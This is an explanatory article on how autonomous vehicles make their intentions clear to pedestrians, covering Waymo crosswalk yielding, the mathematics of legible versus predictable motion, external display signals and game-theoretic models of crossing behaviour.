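# Predictable driving and intent signaling in autonomous vehicles that share roads with people

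## The choice a driverless car faces at a crossing

A driverless car, which researchers usually call an autonomous or automated vehicle, uses software to steer, brake and accelerate with nobody at the wheel. Such cars already carry paying passengers on streets shared with walkers, cyclists and ordinary drivers, who have to guess what the car will do next. A wrong guess is most dangerous for the person on foot. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites a World Health Organization figure that pedestrians made up 23% of road deaths in 2021. For about a decade, engineers and psychologists have argued over how a driverless car should make its next move clear, and whether it needs to do anything special.

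In December 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, described trying to guess whether Waymo robotaxis would stop for him at a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco. When he stepped onto the white stripes and waited, the approaching car often drove straight past him, as Ionescu (2024) recounts in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. The road has a 35 mph limit, and cars passed him even when he was stuck on a small median halfway across, according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* quotes his tally of more than 20 attempts, in which the cars stopped about three times in ten. He tried crossing in heavy and light traffic, crossing with a second person, and sticking one foot out, but none of these worked consistently,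 although a car did stop when he darted into the street.

Waymo told Fowler that its software weighs "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, as well as the speed and closeness of other vehicles. So when Fowler stood still until the car showed that it would stop, he made it less likely to stop. His count at one crosswalk is weak evidence about robotaxis in general, but it shows two separate problems. The cars often did not yield (slow or stop to let another road user go first), though Fowler thought the law required them to, and a light on the roof would not have fixed that. He also could not tell which three cars in ten were going to stop, which is a communication problem. Phil Koopman, who researches autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that the cars could "conspicuously stop", which would help with both problems.

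### What disappears with the driver

A human driver who means to let someone cross slows down. The car's nose dips under braking, and the car may stop well short of the line. Researchers call the information that others read from a vehicle's movement *implicit communication*. The driver can also look the pedestrian in the eye, nod or wave. These are *explicit communication*, or signals sent to inform, as are the horn, the turn signals and a flash of the headlights.

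A driverless car can still communicate through its speed, braking, horn and lamps, but there is no driver to make eye contact, nod or wave, and pedestrians can't check that someone is looking at the road. How much this matters is disputed. De Winter and Dodou (2022) concede in *External human–machine interfaces*, their review of the arguments, that pedestrians often cannot see a driver's eyes anyway because of darkness, sunglasses or glare on the windshield. But the same review describes an eye-tracking experiment in which 36 people walking through a parking garage often glanced at drivers, and a study of a car park in which pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. Car parks have few rules and slow traffic, so pedestrians may look at drivers less often on an ordinary street.

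In an online experiment, Onkhar and colleagues varied when a driver made eye contact and when the car yielded, and participants held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. Eye contact had a strong effect while the car was slowing or waiting. It made no difference when the car was far away, and it did not persuade people to walk in front of a car that was pulling away. Removing the driver therefore matters mainly during a short part of the approach, when the car is too slow to be an obvious threat but too fast for anyone to be sure it will stop.

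### Expected motion and revealing motion

Robotics has terms for what movement alone can convey. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. *Predictable* motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. *Legible* motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. A motion can have one property without the other.

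Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use handwriting to explain the difference between predictable and legible motion. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the page. In a diary they write in their habitual scrawl, which is what a friend who opened it would expect. In the paper's robot example, a hand reaches for one of two objects that are close together. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way it could end at either object. A reach that bows outward, away from the wrong object, is unexpected but reveals the target almost at once. Both definitions are expressed mathematically, using the cost function an observer thinks the robot is minimising.

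People at a crossing don't know whether an approaching car will stop or drive on. A car that brakes as a competent driver usually would, smoothly and no sooner than necessary, moves predictably, but for the first second or so it also looks like a car slowing for some other reason. A car that brakes earlier and harder than necessary is less predictable but more legible, because a car that was going to drive on would not brake like that.

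*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports that novice users read a robot's intent better as its motion grew more exaggerated, up to a threshold. Past that threshold, they found the movement confusing and lost confidence in their reading. Participants in this line of work were judging which object a hand would reach for, and nothing was coming toward them. Only driving experiments can show whether the same threshold exists for someone on a curb.

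### Four options

The simplest option is for the car to drive as people expect. Pedestrians have nothing new to learn, because they have been judging what cars will do since childhood, and the car needs no new equipment. The weakness is that early in the approach, the car's movement doesn't make clear whether it will stop.

Designers can instead exaggerate the motion. A car can brake early, stop far short of the line, deliberately dip its nose or drift sideways within its lane. The moves borrowed from human drivers have an advantage because people already know them. In a study by Sripada and colleagues that de Winter and Dodou describe, 1,104 people watched animated clips of a car that shifted sideways to show it would stop. A shift toward the pedestrian made people expect a stop, but the effect was small. Few understood the manoeuvre, and many thought the car was avoiding them or that a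 driver or the hardware had made a mistake.

A third possibility is to add signals of intent through an *external human-machine interface* (eHMI), the usual name for lights, displays or sounds on the outside of a vehicle that inform people around it. The term dates from around 2016. Designers have proposed LED strips, written words, images projected on the road, spoken messages, googly eyes and a smile, but no design has become the standard. Designers also disagree about whether messages should be *allocentric*, describing what the vehicle is doing ("stopping"), or *egocentric*, telling the pedestrian what to do ("walk"). Instructions test well because people understand them immediately, but they are dangerous if a second car is coming or if the wrong pedestrian thinks the message is for them. For that reason, the reviews compared in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*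 (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) mostly favour allocentric messages, even though pedestrians sometimes prefer instructions.

Last, a car can carry just a *marker lamp*, which shows only that the automated driving system is on. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise marker lamps. Fowler could not have used one to tell whether a car was about to stop, but a pedestrian who sees the lamp can understand why the person in the driver's seat is on the phone and know not to look for a nod. Aviation gives the idea some support, since many accidents there began with pilots who were mistaken about which mode the automation was in.

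A car can use more than one of these at once. The debate is mostly about whether signals added to the car's motion are useful enough to include.

### The case that motion is enough

People who doubt the value of displays point to how pedestrians already behave. For *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Moore and colleagues sent a car that looked driverless, but had a hidden human driver, into everyday traffic without any special signals. Some pedestrians were surprised and others noticed nothing unusual, but all of them crossed in front of it. The paper concludes that in routine interactions the car's motion "may suffice". Observers of ordinary traffic add that drivers seldom use explicit signals anyway. On this view, pedestrians don't need a display. Other researchers don't reject displays but still hold, in the words of Domeyer and colleagues,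 that "behavior is the basis for on-road communication".

The word "routine" matters in that conclusion. A hidden human was braking the car, presumably in a way that people find easy to read, so the result shows that good ordinary driving works without a visible driver, but not that every company's software drives that way. Fowler's afternoons at the crosswalk suggest that some of it did not.

De Winter and Dodou also list disagreement among designers as an argument against displays. One survey had found 70 display concepts by mid-2019. Designers often recommend cyan because red and green already have meanings on the road, but some shades of cyan can be mistaken for green. Most experiments involve one pedestrian and one car. Nobody has settled how a display should address one person in a group, or how a pedestrian should interpret different messages from two cars. De Winter and Dodou suggest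 that these problems may never be resolved, in which case it might be best to have no display.

Displays on driverless cars can also do harm. Traffic already takes much of people's visual attention, and each new light competes for it. In one study in busy city traffic, pedestrians often failed to notice the display. In another, on real roads with a hidden driver, pedestrians looked at the car no more often when it had a display. Even people who notice a display can misread it. In experiments, the word GO, arrows and a red lamp all confused participants, who could not tell whether the message described the car or instructed them. Learning to read a display can also lead to *overtrust*, which means relying on a signal more than its accuracy warrants.

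### The case for displays

Supporters of displays often start from the absence of a driver. *Designing a new language for cars*, from Eindhoven University of Technology, presents its researcher Debargha Dey's work as a search for ways to communicate "when there is no longer a driver to look at". In its example, one car waits to turn into a narrow road while another blocks that road, waiting for the first to go. Because neither is moving, neither gives any implicit cue, and with no humans to wave each other through, they could sit there indefinitely. A car could break the deadlock by creeping forward, as drivers do, but pedestrians in one experiment found creeping hard to interpret, and some wondered whether a driver had made an error.

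De Winter and Dodou's "superhuman performance" argument for displays is stronger, because it does not depend on replacing anything. The software has a plan before the car brakes, and a display can show that plan. In a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, a car began braking 35 metres from the participant, who held a button for as long as crossing felt safe. The display switched to its yielding message at 50, 35 or 20 metres. Participants felt safe sooner with a display than without one, and the gain was largest when the message came at 50 metres, before the car began to slow.

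The display helps most between 50 and 35 metres, where the pedestrian has nothing else to go on, so a false message there could kill. Kaleefathullah and colleagues showed this danger in another virtual-reality experiment. After 18 encounters, a light strip signalled a stop that the car did not make. Many participants stepped into the road, and some walked into the virtual car.

Supporters also point out that people want displays. In De Clercq's experiment, 23 of 28 participants ranked the car without a display last among five designs. But popularity is weak evidence of usefulness, because in the city-traffic study where pedestrians had overlooked the display, most of them still said they liked the idea.

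The last argument is that people also misread motion. Habibovic and Davidsson analysed 56 crashes at intersections in Europe between motor vehicles and people on foot or on bicycles. In 36 of them the victim had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, sometimes by assuming that the driver had seen them and would adjust. A display would fill only part of this gap in implicit communication. Software that has failed to detect a cyclist cannot send that cyclist a message, and the absence of a signal warns only people who have learned to expect one. Better detection and earlier braking would help with the same crashes, as the reviewers acknowledge.

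### When, for whom and in which form

Tran and colleagues, including Debargha Dey, think the question should be when a display helps, for whom, and in which form, rather than whether it helps. Vehicle motion may be enough where rules and signals are clear, but fall short in a shared space where nobody has an obvious right of way. People may need more reassurance where driverless cars are new than where they are familiar. Children, older people and people with disabilities may benefit more than a confident adult who crosses the same street every day. Text works poorly for people who don't read the language, and people have to learn what abstract lights mean.

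Signals on driverless cars have been compared to the audible and vibrating signals that help blind people at crossings. Those were contested at first, and even the main American organisations of blind people disagreed about whether they were necessary. The dispute eased once the question became which intersections should have them and what kind. For cars, the same reasoning supports a small set of signals that every car uses, with fixed colours and simple shapes, and optional additions for particular places or users.

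The 2026 virtual-reality study *Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* similarly argues that a signal should "complement, rather than replace, safe and legible yielding behaviour". This is probably the most defensible of the three positions, but it is also the hardest to test, because almost any result fits the claim that displays sometimes help. Optional displays can also confuse pedestrians. If cars show a yielding light in one district but not in the next, a pedestrian who sees no light cannot tell whether the car will drive on or just doesn't have one.

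Evidence about these conditions depends on the method used to gather it. Tran and colleagues note that virtual-reality experiments tend to find clear benefits from displays, while tests with physical prototypes and hidden drivers give mixed results. The US Department of Transportation's summary *Laboratory-based Tests Suggest the Use of External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022) reports better comprehension in the laboratory, which does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. The team that ran the 2026 study does not treat the earlier crossing it measured as safer crossing. Formal models can show what a car's motion ought to reveal to an ideal observer. Simulator experiments isolate a single cue, and trials with real vehicles add physical presence and daylight. The equipment companies install, and the rules on it, show what has been adopted outside the laboratory. Observation in traffic shows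 how people behave when they are not study participants, and crash records count the outcome that matters most. The newest kind of evidence comes from driving policies, the learned functions that turn what a vehicle observes into steering and speed, because training may or may not teach them to communicate.

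## Mathematics of expected and intent-revealing motion

Someone on a curb who watches a car slow down infers the purpose of that motion. In 2013, Dragan and colleagues expressed this kind of inference mathematically, so that a robot could score a motion by how an observer would interpret it. Dragan and Srinivasa published the full derivation a year later. They wrote it for robot hands reaching for objects on a table, but the algebra works just as well for a car that may or may not stop at a crosswalk.

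### What an observer expects

The derivation starts from what psychologists call the principle of rational action, which holds that people expect anything pursuing a goal to pursue it efficiently. Experiments suggest that even six-month-old infants see a humanoid robot's movements as goal-directed.

The formalism measures efficiency by assigning every motion a cost, C. For a reaching hand, Dragan and Srinivasa used squared speed added up over the whole motion, which is lowest for a straight reach at a steady speed. If the observer knows the goal, the most predictable motion is the one with the lowest C. A motion's predictability score is exp(−C), so each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

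### What an observer infers

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to infer it, and the calculation for that begins with Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal G, given the path so far, is proportional to how likely that path would be if G were the true goal, times how likely G seemed beforehand:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

The last term can be equal for all goals if the observer knows nothing in advance. The middle term takes more work. Dragan and colleagues treat it as a share: of all the motions that lead from the start to G, how many begin with the path the observer has just seen? Each motion counts in proportion to exp(−C), so cheap motions are likely and wasteful ones are unlikely but possible. Because costs add up along a path, the share splits into three pieces:

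P(path so far | G) = exp(−C(path so far)) × (sum of exp(−C) over every way of finishing) / (sum of exp(−C) over every way of making the whole trip)

Both sums run over infinitely many motions. Laplace's method, a standard approximation, replaces each of them with a constant times its largest term, which belongs to the cheapest motion. When C is quadratic, as squared speed is, the same constant appears above and below the line and cancels. If V_G(x) stands for the cost of the cheapest motion from point x to goal G, the result is

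P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(current point)) / exp(−V_G(start)) × P(G)

The numerator contains the total cost of a trip to G that begins the way this one has, and the denominator contains the cost of the best possible trip. A goal is therefore probable if the path so far would be a sensible way to start toward it. Dividing by the sum over all goals turns the results into probabilities and cancels the cost of the path so far, which is the same for every goal. The goals then differ in how much the cost of reaching each one has fallen since the start.

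Legibility is then an average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, taken over the whole motion:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest the weight f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration, so that early moments count most. In an eight-second stop, the first second counts fifteen times as much as the last.

### Why the two can conflict

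Predictable motion follows a path that is likely given the goal, while legible motion follows a path from which the goal is likely. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) explain in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that the two coincide when the efficient motion toward the true goal would make no sense for any other goal. For example, a robot in a corridor only has to move toward one end to show that it is going there.

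When two objects are close together, a straight reach keeps the observer's probabilities near one half for much of the way. A reach that bends outward separates them, because it is a slightly inefficient way to reach the right object and a very inefficient way to reach the wrong one. Dragan and Srinivasa's optimiser produced this bend without being programmed to exaggerate. It started from the straight reach and repeatedly made small changes that raised the legibility score. The closer together the objects were, the more the reach bent. With three objects in a row and the middle one as the goal, the straight reach was also the most legible, because a bend either way would suggest a neighbour. If moving toward a nearby obstacle helped distinguish the goals, the optimiser moved the hand closer to it than an observer would expect. A car that shifts sideways to show its intent could move toward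 parked cars for the same reason.

### A car 40 metres from a crosswalk

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 40 m from a crosswalk, and a pedestrian thinks it is equally likely to stop or drive on. The cost of a motion is 0.2 × squared acceleration × time, so driving at a steady speed has zero cost and hard braking has a high cost. Suppose also that the ordinary way to stop is constant braking.

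Stopping from 10 m/s in 40 m takes 10² / (2 × 40) = 1.25 m/s² of braking for eight seconds. The penalty for that braking is 0.2 × 1.25² × 8 = 2.5, which is V_stop(start). Driving on has no penalty, so V_drive(start) is 0.

If the car holds its speed for one second, it has accumulated no cost and is 30 m away. Stopping from there requires braking at 1.67 m/s² for six seconds, which has a cost of 3.33. The weight for "will stop" is exp(−0 − 3.33 + 2.5) = 0.43, and the weight for "will drive on" is 1. The probability that the car will stop has fallen to 0.43 / 1.43, or about 0.30.

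If the car brakes at 1.25 m/s² instead, after one second it is travelling at 8.75 m/s with 30.6 m to go. The cost so far is 0.31 and the rest of the stop will add 2.19, for the original total of 2.5, so the weight for "will stop" is 1. For a car that was going to drive on, the braking has added an unnecessary 0.31, and if it has to regain 10 m/s at the same rate, that will add another 0.31. Its weight is exp(−0.62) = 0.54, and the probability of "will stop" is 1 / 1.54, or 0.65. The same steps give the two harder cases in the table.

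| First second | Speed after | Distance left | Cost so far | Cost to finish stopping | Cost to regain speed | Weight, "will stop" | Weight, "will drive on" | Probability of "will stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds speed | 10 m/s | 30 m | 0 | 3.33 | 0 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Brakes at 1.25 m/s² | 8.75 m/s | 30.6 m | 0.31 | 2.19 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 8 m/s | 31 m | 0.80 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
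| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 6 m/s | 32 m | 3.20 | 0.68 | 3.20 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.99 |

With ordinary braking, the pedestrian still faces about a one-in-three chance that the car will drive on, which is a high risk for stepping into the road. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) similarly reports that a car that yields comfortably may give a pedestrian too little evidence to act on. Braking at 4 m/s² makes it almost certain to the pedestrian that the car is stopping, but it raises the total cost of the stop from 2.5 to 3.9, so the motion becomes more legible and less predictable.

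Braking at 2 m/s² hardly conflicts with predictability. No path to a stop could have a weight above 1 if 2.5 were the lowest cost, so the weight of 1.05 in the third row shows that constant braking only approximates the lowest-cost stop. The lowest-cost stop that doesn't overrun the line starts at 1.67 m/s² and eases off steadily over twelve seconds, for a total cost of 2.22. Using that as the baseline changes the first three probabilities only slightly, to 0.32, 0.64 and 0.83.

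The assumption about regaining speed matters more. If a car that drives on can continue at its new, lower speed, 0.65 and 0.84 drop to 0.58 and 0.70. A pedestrian who has seen many drivers slow a little and roll through the crosswalk might well expect this, so the same braking would give them weaker evidence that the car will yield.

### Tests with people

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people's judgments follow the scores. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that were close together. The character was a moving point, a two-armed robot named HERB, or a human whose head they had cropped out of the frame. Each character made both a predictable reach and a legible one.

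One group, who knew the goal, imagined and drew the motion they expected, then watched the video and rated the match from 1 to 7. The predictable reach scored 0.8 points higher on average. It scored higher for the point and the human, but HERB's legible reach matched expectations at least as well as its predictable one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, each described a different motion. One thought the hand was too big to pass the other object, and another expected the robot to grasp the bottle from above.

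The other group wasn't told the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. The legible reach earned 6.75 on a score that combined speed and correctness, compared with 5.73 for the predictable reach and 2.5 for random guessing. In both groups, the choice of motion explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. The difference in legibility was also weaker for the human character than for the point or HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm ideas about how humans move that even a slightly odd reach makes them less sure of the goal. People also have firm ideas about how cars move, after decades of watching humans drive them, so a car may have less room to exaggerate its motion than an unfamiliar robot.

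In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) then had people work beside the robot on a shared physical task. Teamwork was most fluent with legible motion, less fluent with predictable motion, and least fluent with motion that only avoided collisions. The gap between legible and predictable motion was the smaller of the two, so most of the benefit came from moving as people expected.

### How far exaggeration can go

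The formula is flawed because it puts no limit on how far the optimiser can exaggerate a motion. In a scene with two goals, bending further away from the wrong one always raises the score. In the car example, harder braking keeps pushing the probability toward 1. But at some point, real observers stop comparing the two goals and start to wonder whether the robot is broken or doing something else entirely.

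Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is a *trust region*, in which the optimiser may raise legibility only while C stays at or below a limit, β. To find a good limit, they made seven versions of the moving point's path. One was the predictable path, and the other six had limits that doubled from 10 to 320. They analysed answers from 297 people, each of whom saw one version. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. The size of the limit explained about 20% of the variation, a much stronger effect than in the first experiment.

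Contrary to prediction, legibility did not fall significantly at the largest limits. Many people had stopped the video almost at once, and others waited until the end, when the goal was obvious, so the score did not capture any confusion in between. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path and then had to identify the robot's goal. They were more confident and more often right at β = 40 than at either extreme, and at β = 320 they were much more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object. The evidence that too much exaggeration confuses people comes from this second, smaller study.

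The value 40 applies to one point on one screen, and researchers would have to find the limit for cars through simulator experiments. If the limit in the crosswalk example were 3, braking at 2 m/s² for the first second would stay within it, but braking at 4 m/s² would not.

Independent tests have given the formula weaker support. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) scored the same set of hand-designed robot reaches with ten legibility measures, including Dragan's, and compared the scores with the guesses of 640 people. Most correlations were around 0.5. The clear exception was a measure that takes people's guesses as input, which defeats the purpose of predicting them. In a second test, with 102 people and three camera angles, Dragan's measure ranked a straight reach as the clearer of two, but people found it less clear. That test used only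 two reaches, so it is weak evidence about the measure in general, but the correlations around 0.5 in the first test are a reason to treat a figure like 0.84 as a rough guide.

### Several people watching from different places

The original formula assumes an observer who sees everything. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, instead uses an observer who sees a flat image from a particular spot, and computes the cost of the motion in that image. A reach that swings to the right is clear from the front, but the swing is hardly noticeable from the side. For someone at the side, their optimiser lifted the hand instead, because the farther bottle appears higher in that view. The lifted reach would be less clear to an observer who could see everything, so an exaggeration that helps one viewer can be worse for another.

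A pedestrian about to cross sees the approaching car almost head on. From there, a sideways shift is easy to see, while a second of braking only makes the car's image grow a little more slowly. A cyclist waiting in a side street sees the car from the side, so braking is easy to see and a sideways shift is hard to see. Parked vehicles can also block the view. When Nikolaidis and colleagues hid part of the path from the observer, changes to the hidden part did not improve legibility, and their optimiser exaggerated the motion only where the observer could see it. If a car brakes firmly behind a parked van, a pedestrian misses the most informative second of its motion but can still see how slowly it emerges.

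*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several observers, each of whom sees only part of the scene and has a motive between −1 (hostile) and +1 (friendly). The planner is designed to inform friendly observers and to mislead or avoid hostile ones, such as opponents in a game. With one friendly observer, it scored 0.452 for legibility, barely better than a straight path at 0.440. A path optimised for an observer who sees everything scored 0.333 because it curved out of the real observer's view. When the views of a friendly and a mildly hostile observer overlapped completely, the planner's path was less legible to the friendly observer than a straight path was, scoring 0.390 against 0.431.

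All of these numbers come from the observer model, with no human participants, and the modelled observers stood still. The planner was also prone to the familiar problem of excess, with its paths becoming more and more extreme as the rounds of optimisation increased from 80 to 1,000. Few observers on a street are hostile, but they need different things from the same motion, so going straight might be a decent compromise more often than the single-observer examples suggest.

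### Drivers behind and lines on the road

Braking that makes a car's intent clear to a pedestrian can put the driver behind at risk. If that driver takes one second to react to braking at 4 m/s², the car ahead is by then 4 m/s slower and the gap has shrunk by 2 m. The driver behind may not see the pedestrian, and so has no reason to expect the braking. The cost function in the crosswalk example leaves out this risk. A planner could add a penalty for surprising the follower, which would in effect shrink the trust region whenever another car is close behind.

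*Legible Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving on Highways* (Brüdigam, Ahmic and colleagues, 2018) adds legibility to a planning method that many automated cars use. In model predictive control, the car plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The paper adds a legibility term to the usual planning objective, which covers comfort and distance keeping. It does not change the safety limits, so the car can signal its intent only through motion that those limits already allow.

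The simulation was set on a two-lane highway. The automated car, travelling at about 105 km/h, was behind a slower car in the right lane, and a faster car was approaching in the left lane. The automated car could pull out first or wait. Without the legibility term, the faster car could not infer which it would do, so it slowed down and hung back. With the term, an automated car that planned to wait dropped back and moved to the right side of its lane. The faster car's estimated probability that it would stay in that lane rose above 85%, and the faster car overtook. When the automated car planned to go first, it moved left within its lane, and the faster car opened a gap.

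Brüdigam and colleagues' planner was almost certain to succeed, because it used almost the same rule that they had written for how the other car guesses. No human drivers judged the motion. The simulated lane was 5.25 m wide, far more than the 3.5 to 3.75 m common on motorways. This left a 1.83 m wide car 1.7 m on each side for signalling, compared with about 0.8 m in a 3.5 m lane. The planner handled one observer and two manoeuvres, and ran too slowly for a real car. Still, signalling inside fixed safety limits is more cautious than cutting in on other drivers to make them react, as some planners do.

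Brüdigam and colleagues point out that a car also needs to know when to signal its intent, since an empty highway has nobody to inform. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), Shi, Grislain and colleagues trained a generator of robot paths with an adjustable setting that runs from −1 (ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). In simulated reaching tasks, the paths changed smoothly with the setting. Their legibility score, however, ignores velocity and judges each position alone. For a car approaching a crosswalk, that would discard the evidence of its intent, since a car that is about to stop and one that isn't pass through the same positions.

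### Which goals are on the list?

The formula compares the goals on a list. The list is obvious for objects on a table but less so on a street, where a car that slows down might be about to stop for the pedestrian, turn into a driveway, let a passenger out or creep over a speed bump. Suppose there is a driveway just before the crosswalk, and a car turning into it would brake in about the same way as one that was stopping. If turning gets the same weight as stopping, the probability that a car braking at 2 m/s² is stopping falls from 0.84 to 0.46, even though the car moves in the same way.

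It may also help for a robot's motion to signal something other than its destination. In the first of two hallway studies by Goyal and colleagues, 45 people walked back and forth past an oncoming robot, placing stickers on pads at each end. They moved more smoothly, and found the robot more competent and less tiring, when its motion signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination. People passing in a corridor have to avoid a collision and rarely care where the other is going. By the same logic, a pedestrian needs to know whether a car will leave a safe gap, which is a narrower question than where it is headed.

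In the second study, also with 45 people, the walkers were distracted. Legible motion still made their paths smoother, although their ratings of the robot didn't consistently improve. The mathematics represents distraction with a number that divides all the costs, so that low-cost and high-cost motions look more alike. If that number is 3, the 0.84 in the crosswalk example falls to 0.63. As it grows without limit, every goal becomes equally likely, whatever the car does.

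Words avoid the problem of the list because they name the intent. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of signal on a four-legged robot. In the study, 210 people each watched ten short videos, with scenes that included a crosswalk, and said what they thought the robot would do next. Without any signal, 14% of the answers were right. Body movements such as leaning, bowing or pointing an arm raised that to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. Combining signals that agreed did not make people more accurate than speech or text alone. People were slightly less confident with body movement than with no signal (4.2 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale), even though they were right about three times as often.

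The result favours displays, but the comparison gave them an advantage. Cohen and colleagues enlarged the display in the videos, and text such as "TURNING LEFT" nearly repeats one of the answer choices. Within each scene, the robot followed the same path whatever the signal, so the 44% measures poses that the team took from animation and earlier robot research and did not optimise for legibility. A car has no arms to point with and can't bow much. It signals mainly by changing speed, which the study did not test.

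At a crosswalk, the car's goal can also depend on the observer. By standing still, for example, Geoffrey Fowler made the Waymo cars less likely to stop. The formula leaves out this feedback because it assumes that the robot chose its goal before moving and that the observer only watches.

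## Models in which car and person react to each other

Many planners for automated cars leave out how people react to the car. They forecast where each person is going, treat that forecast as a moving obstacle and plan a path around it. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes how a car planned this way changes lanes. It waits for the other driver to pass and never edges over to find out whether that driver would make room.

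In a crowd, every path open to the car may cross someone's predicted position, so the car stops and stays stopped. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. People can also cause it on purpose. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) reports that when an automated minibus ran for several weeks in La Rochelle and Trikala, pedestrians and drivers learned that it stopped for any obstacle, and they regularly pushed in front of it, some for fun. To model people who learn what a car will do and act on it, researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

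### The crossing as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Whoever swerves loses, but if neither swerves, both lose far more. A crossing has the same structure. Suppose a pedestrian and a car each choose, at the same moment, to go or to wait. Going first carries no penalty, and waiting while the other goes carries a penalty of 1. If both wait, each gets a penalty of 2 because they have to start again. A collision carries a penalty of 100 for the pedestrian and 50 for the car. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figures for a high-speed collision between a car and a family crossing the street.

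| | Car waits | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 2, car 2 | Pedestrian 1, car 0 |
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian 0, car 1 | Pedestrian 100, car 50 |

Let q be the chance that the car goes. The pedestrian's expected loss is 100q from stepping out and 1 × q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 − q from waiting. Stepping out therefore has the lower expected loss when 100q < 2 − q, or when q is below 2/101, about 2%. For the car, going has the lower expected loss when the chance that the pedestrian steps out is below 2/51, about 4%.

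If the car always yields, q is 0 and the pedestrian should step out every time. The car loses 1 for each pedestrian, and if pedestrians keep arriving, it never gets through.

The game has three *Nash equilibria*, which are pairs of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone. In two of them, one side goes and the other waits, but the losses in the game don't determine which side goes. In the third, both sides choose at random, with the car going 2% of the time and the pedestrian stepping out 4% of the time. Both wait in 94% of encounters, and they collide in about one in 1,300. Each side's average loss is almost 2, so the car would be better off always yielding, with a loss of 1.

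A small chance of going doesn't help the car in this version of the game. If it goes 3% of the time, a calculating pedestrian waits, but the car also waits the other 97% of the time, and its average loss is 1.94. The car would have to go more than half the time to do better than one that always yields.

In Lanzetti and colleagues' model of a car meeting a family that wants to cross the road, the car can keep its speed, stop, or slow down without stopping. If both sides act as safely as possible, the car stops, the family waits and nobody moves. If the car keeps its speed because it expects the family to wait, even a small chance that they cross anyway outweighs the benefit. Slowing down while the family waits delays the car only a little and protects both sides. This is not an equilibrium in the standard analysis, but it becomes one when each side prepares for the other to deviate somewhat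 from the expected behaviour. However, pedestrians find it hard to tell what a car that slows without stopping will do.

### Cities where every car yields

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game of chicken to city streets. Pedestrians now wait partly because a human driver might be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. Manufacturers have strong reasons to remove that doubt. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, reported that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles. Millard-Ball argues that if automated cars avoid risk, pedestrians can cross "with impunity". He thinks this might push cities toward neighbourhoods designed for walking, but it might also put people off automated cars, because they would be slow in town. His summary for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous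 Vehicles* (2016), describes an imagined 2050 in which Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix are gridlocked.

The argument depends on pedestrians knowing which cars will yield. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that automated cars will arrive gradually, so people may not be able to tell them from human-driven ones. In the worked example, if human drivers yield half the time and automated cars always yield, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart should wait unless more than 96% of cars are automated. A marker lamp would remove the protection that automated cars get from this uncertainty, because it identifies the cars that always stop.

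A car programmed to yield can do so only if it has room to stop. At 35 mph, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 20 m, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. It can stop for someone who steps out 40 m ahead but will hit someone who steps out 10 m ahead. Pedestrians can therefore safely step out in front of such a car only if they judge its speed and distance well.

People also have different costs. For someone running to catch a bus, waiting might cost ten times as much, which raises the threshold from 2% to 18%. Someone who puts the cost of a collision at 1,000 has a threshold of only 0.2%. The car cannot observe these costs. Some people, such as small children or adults looking at a phone, don't weigh them at all. If 5% of pedestrians step out without looking, a car that always goes has an average cost of 2.5, compared with 1.95 if it waits.

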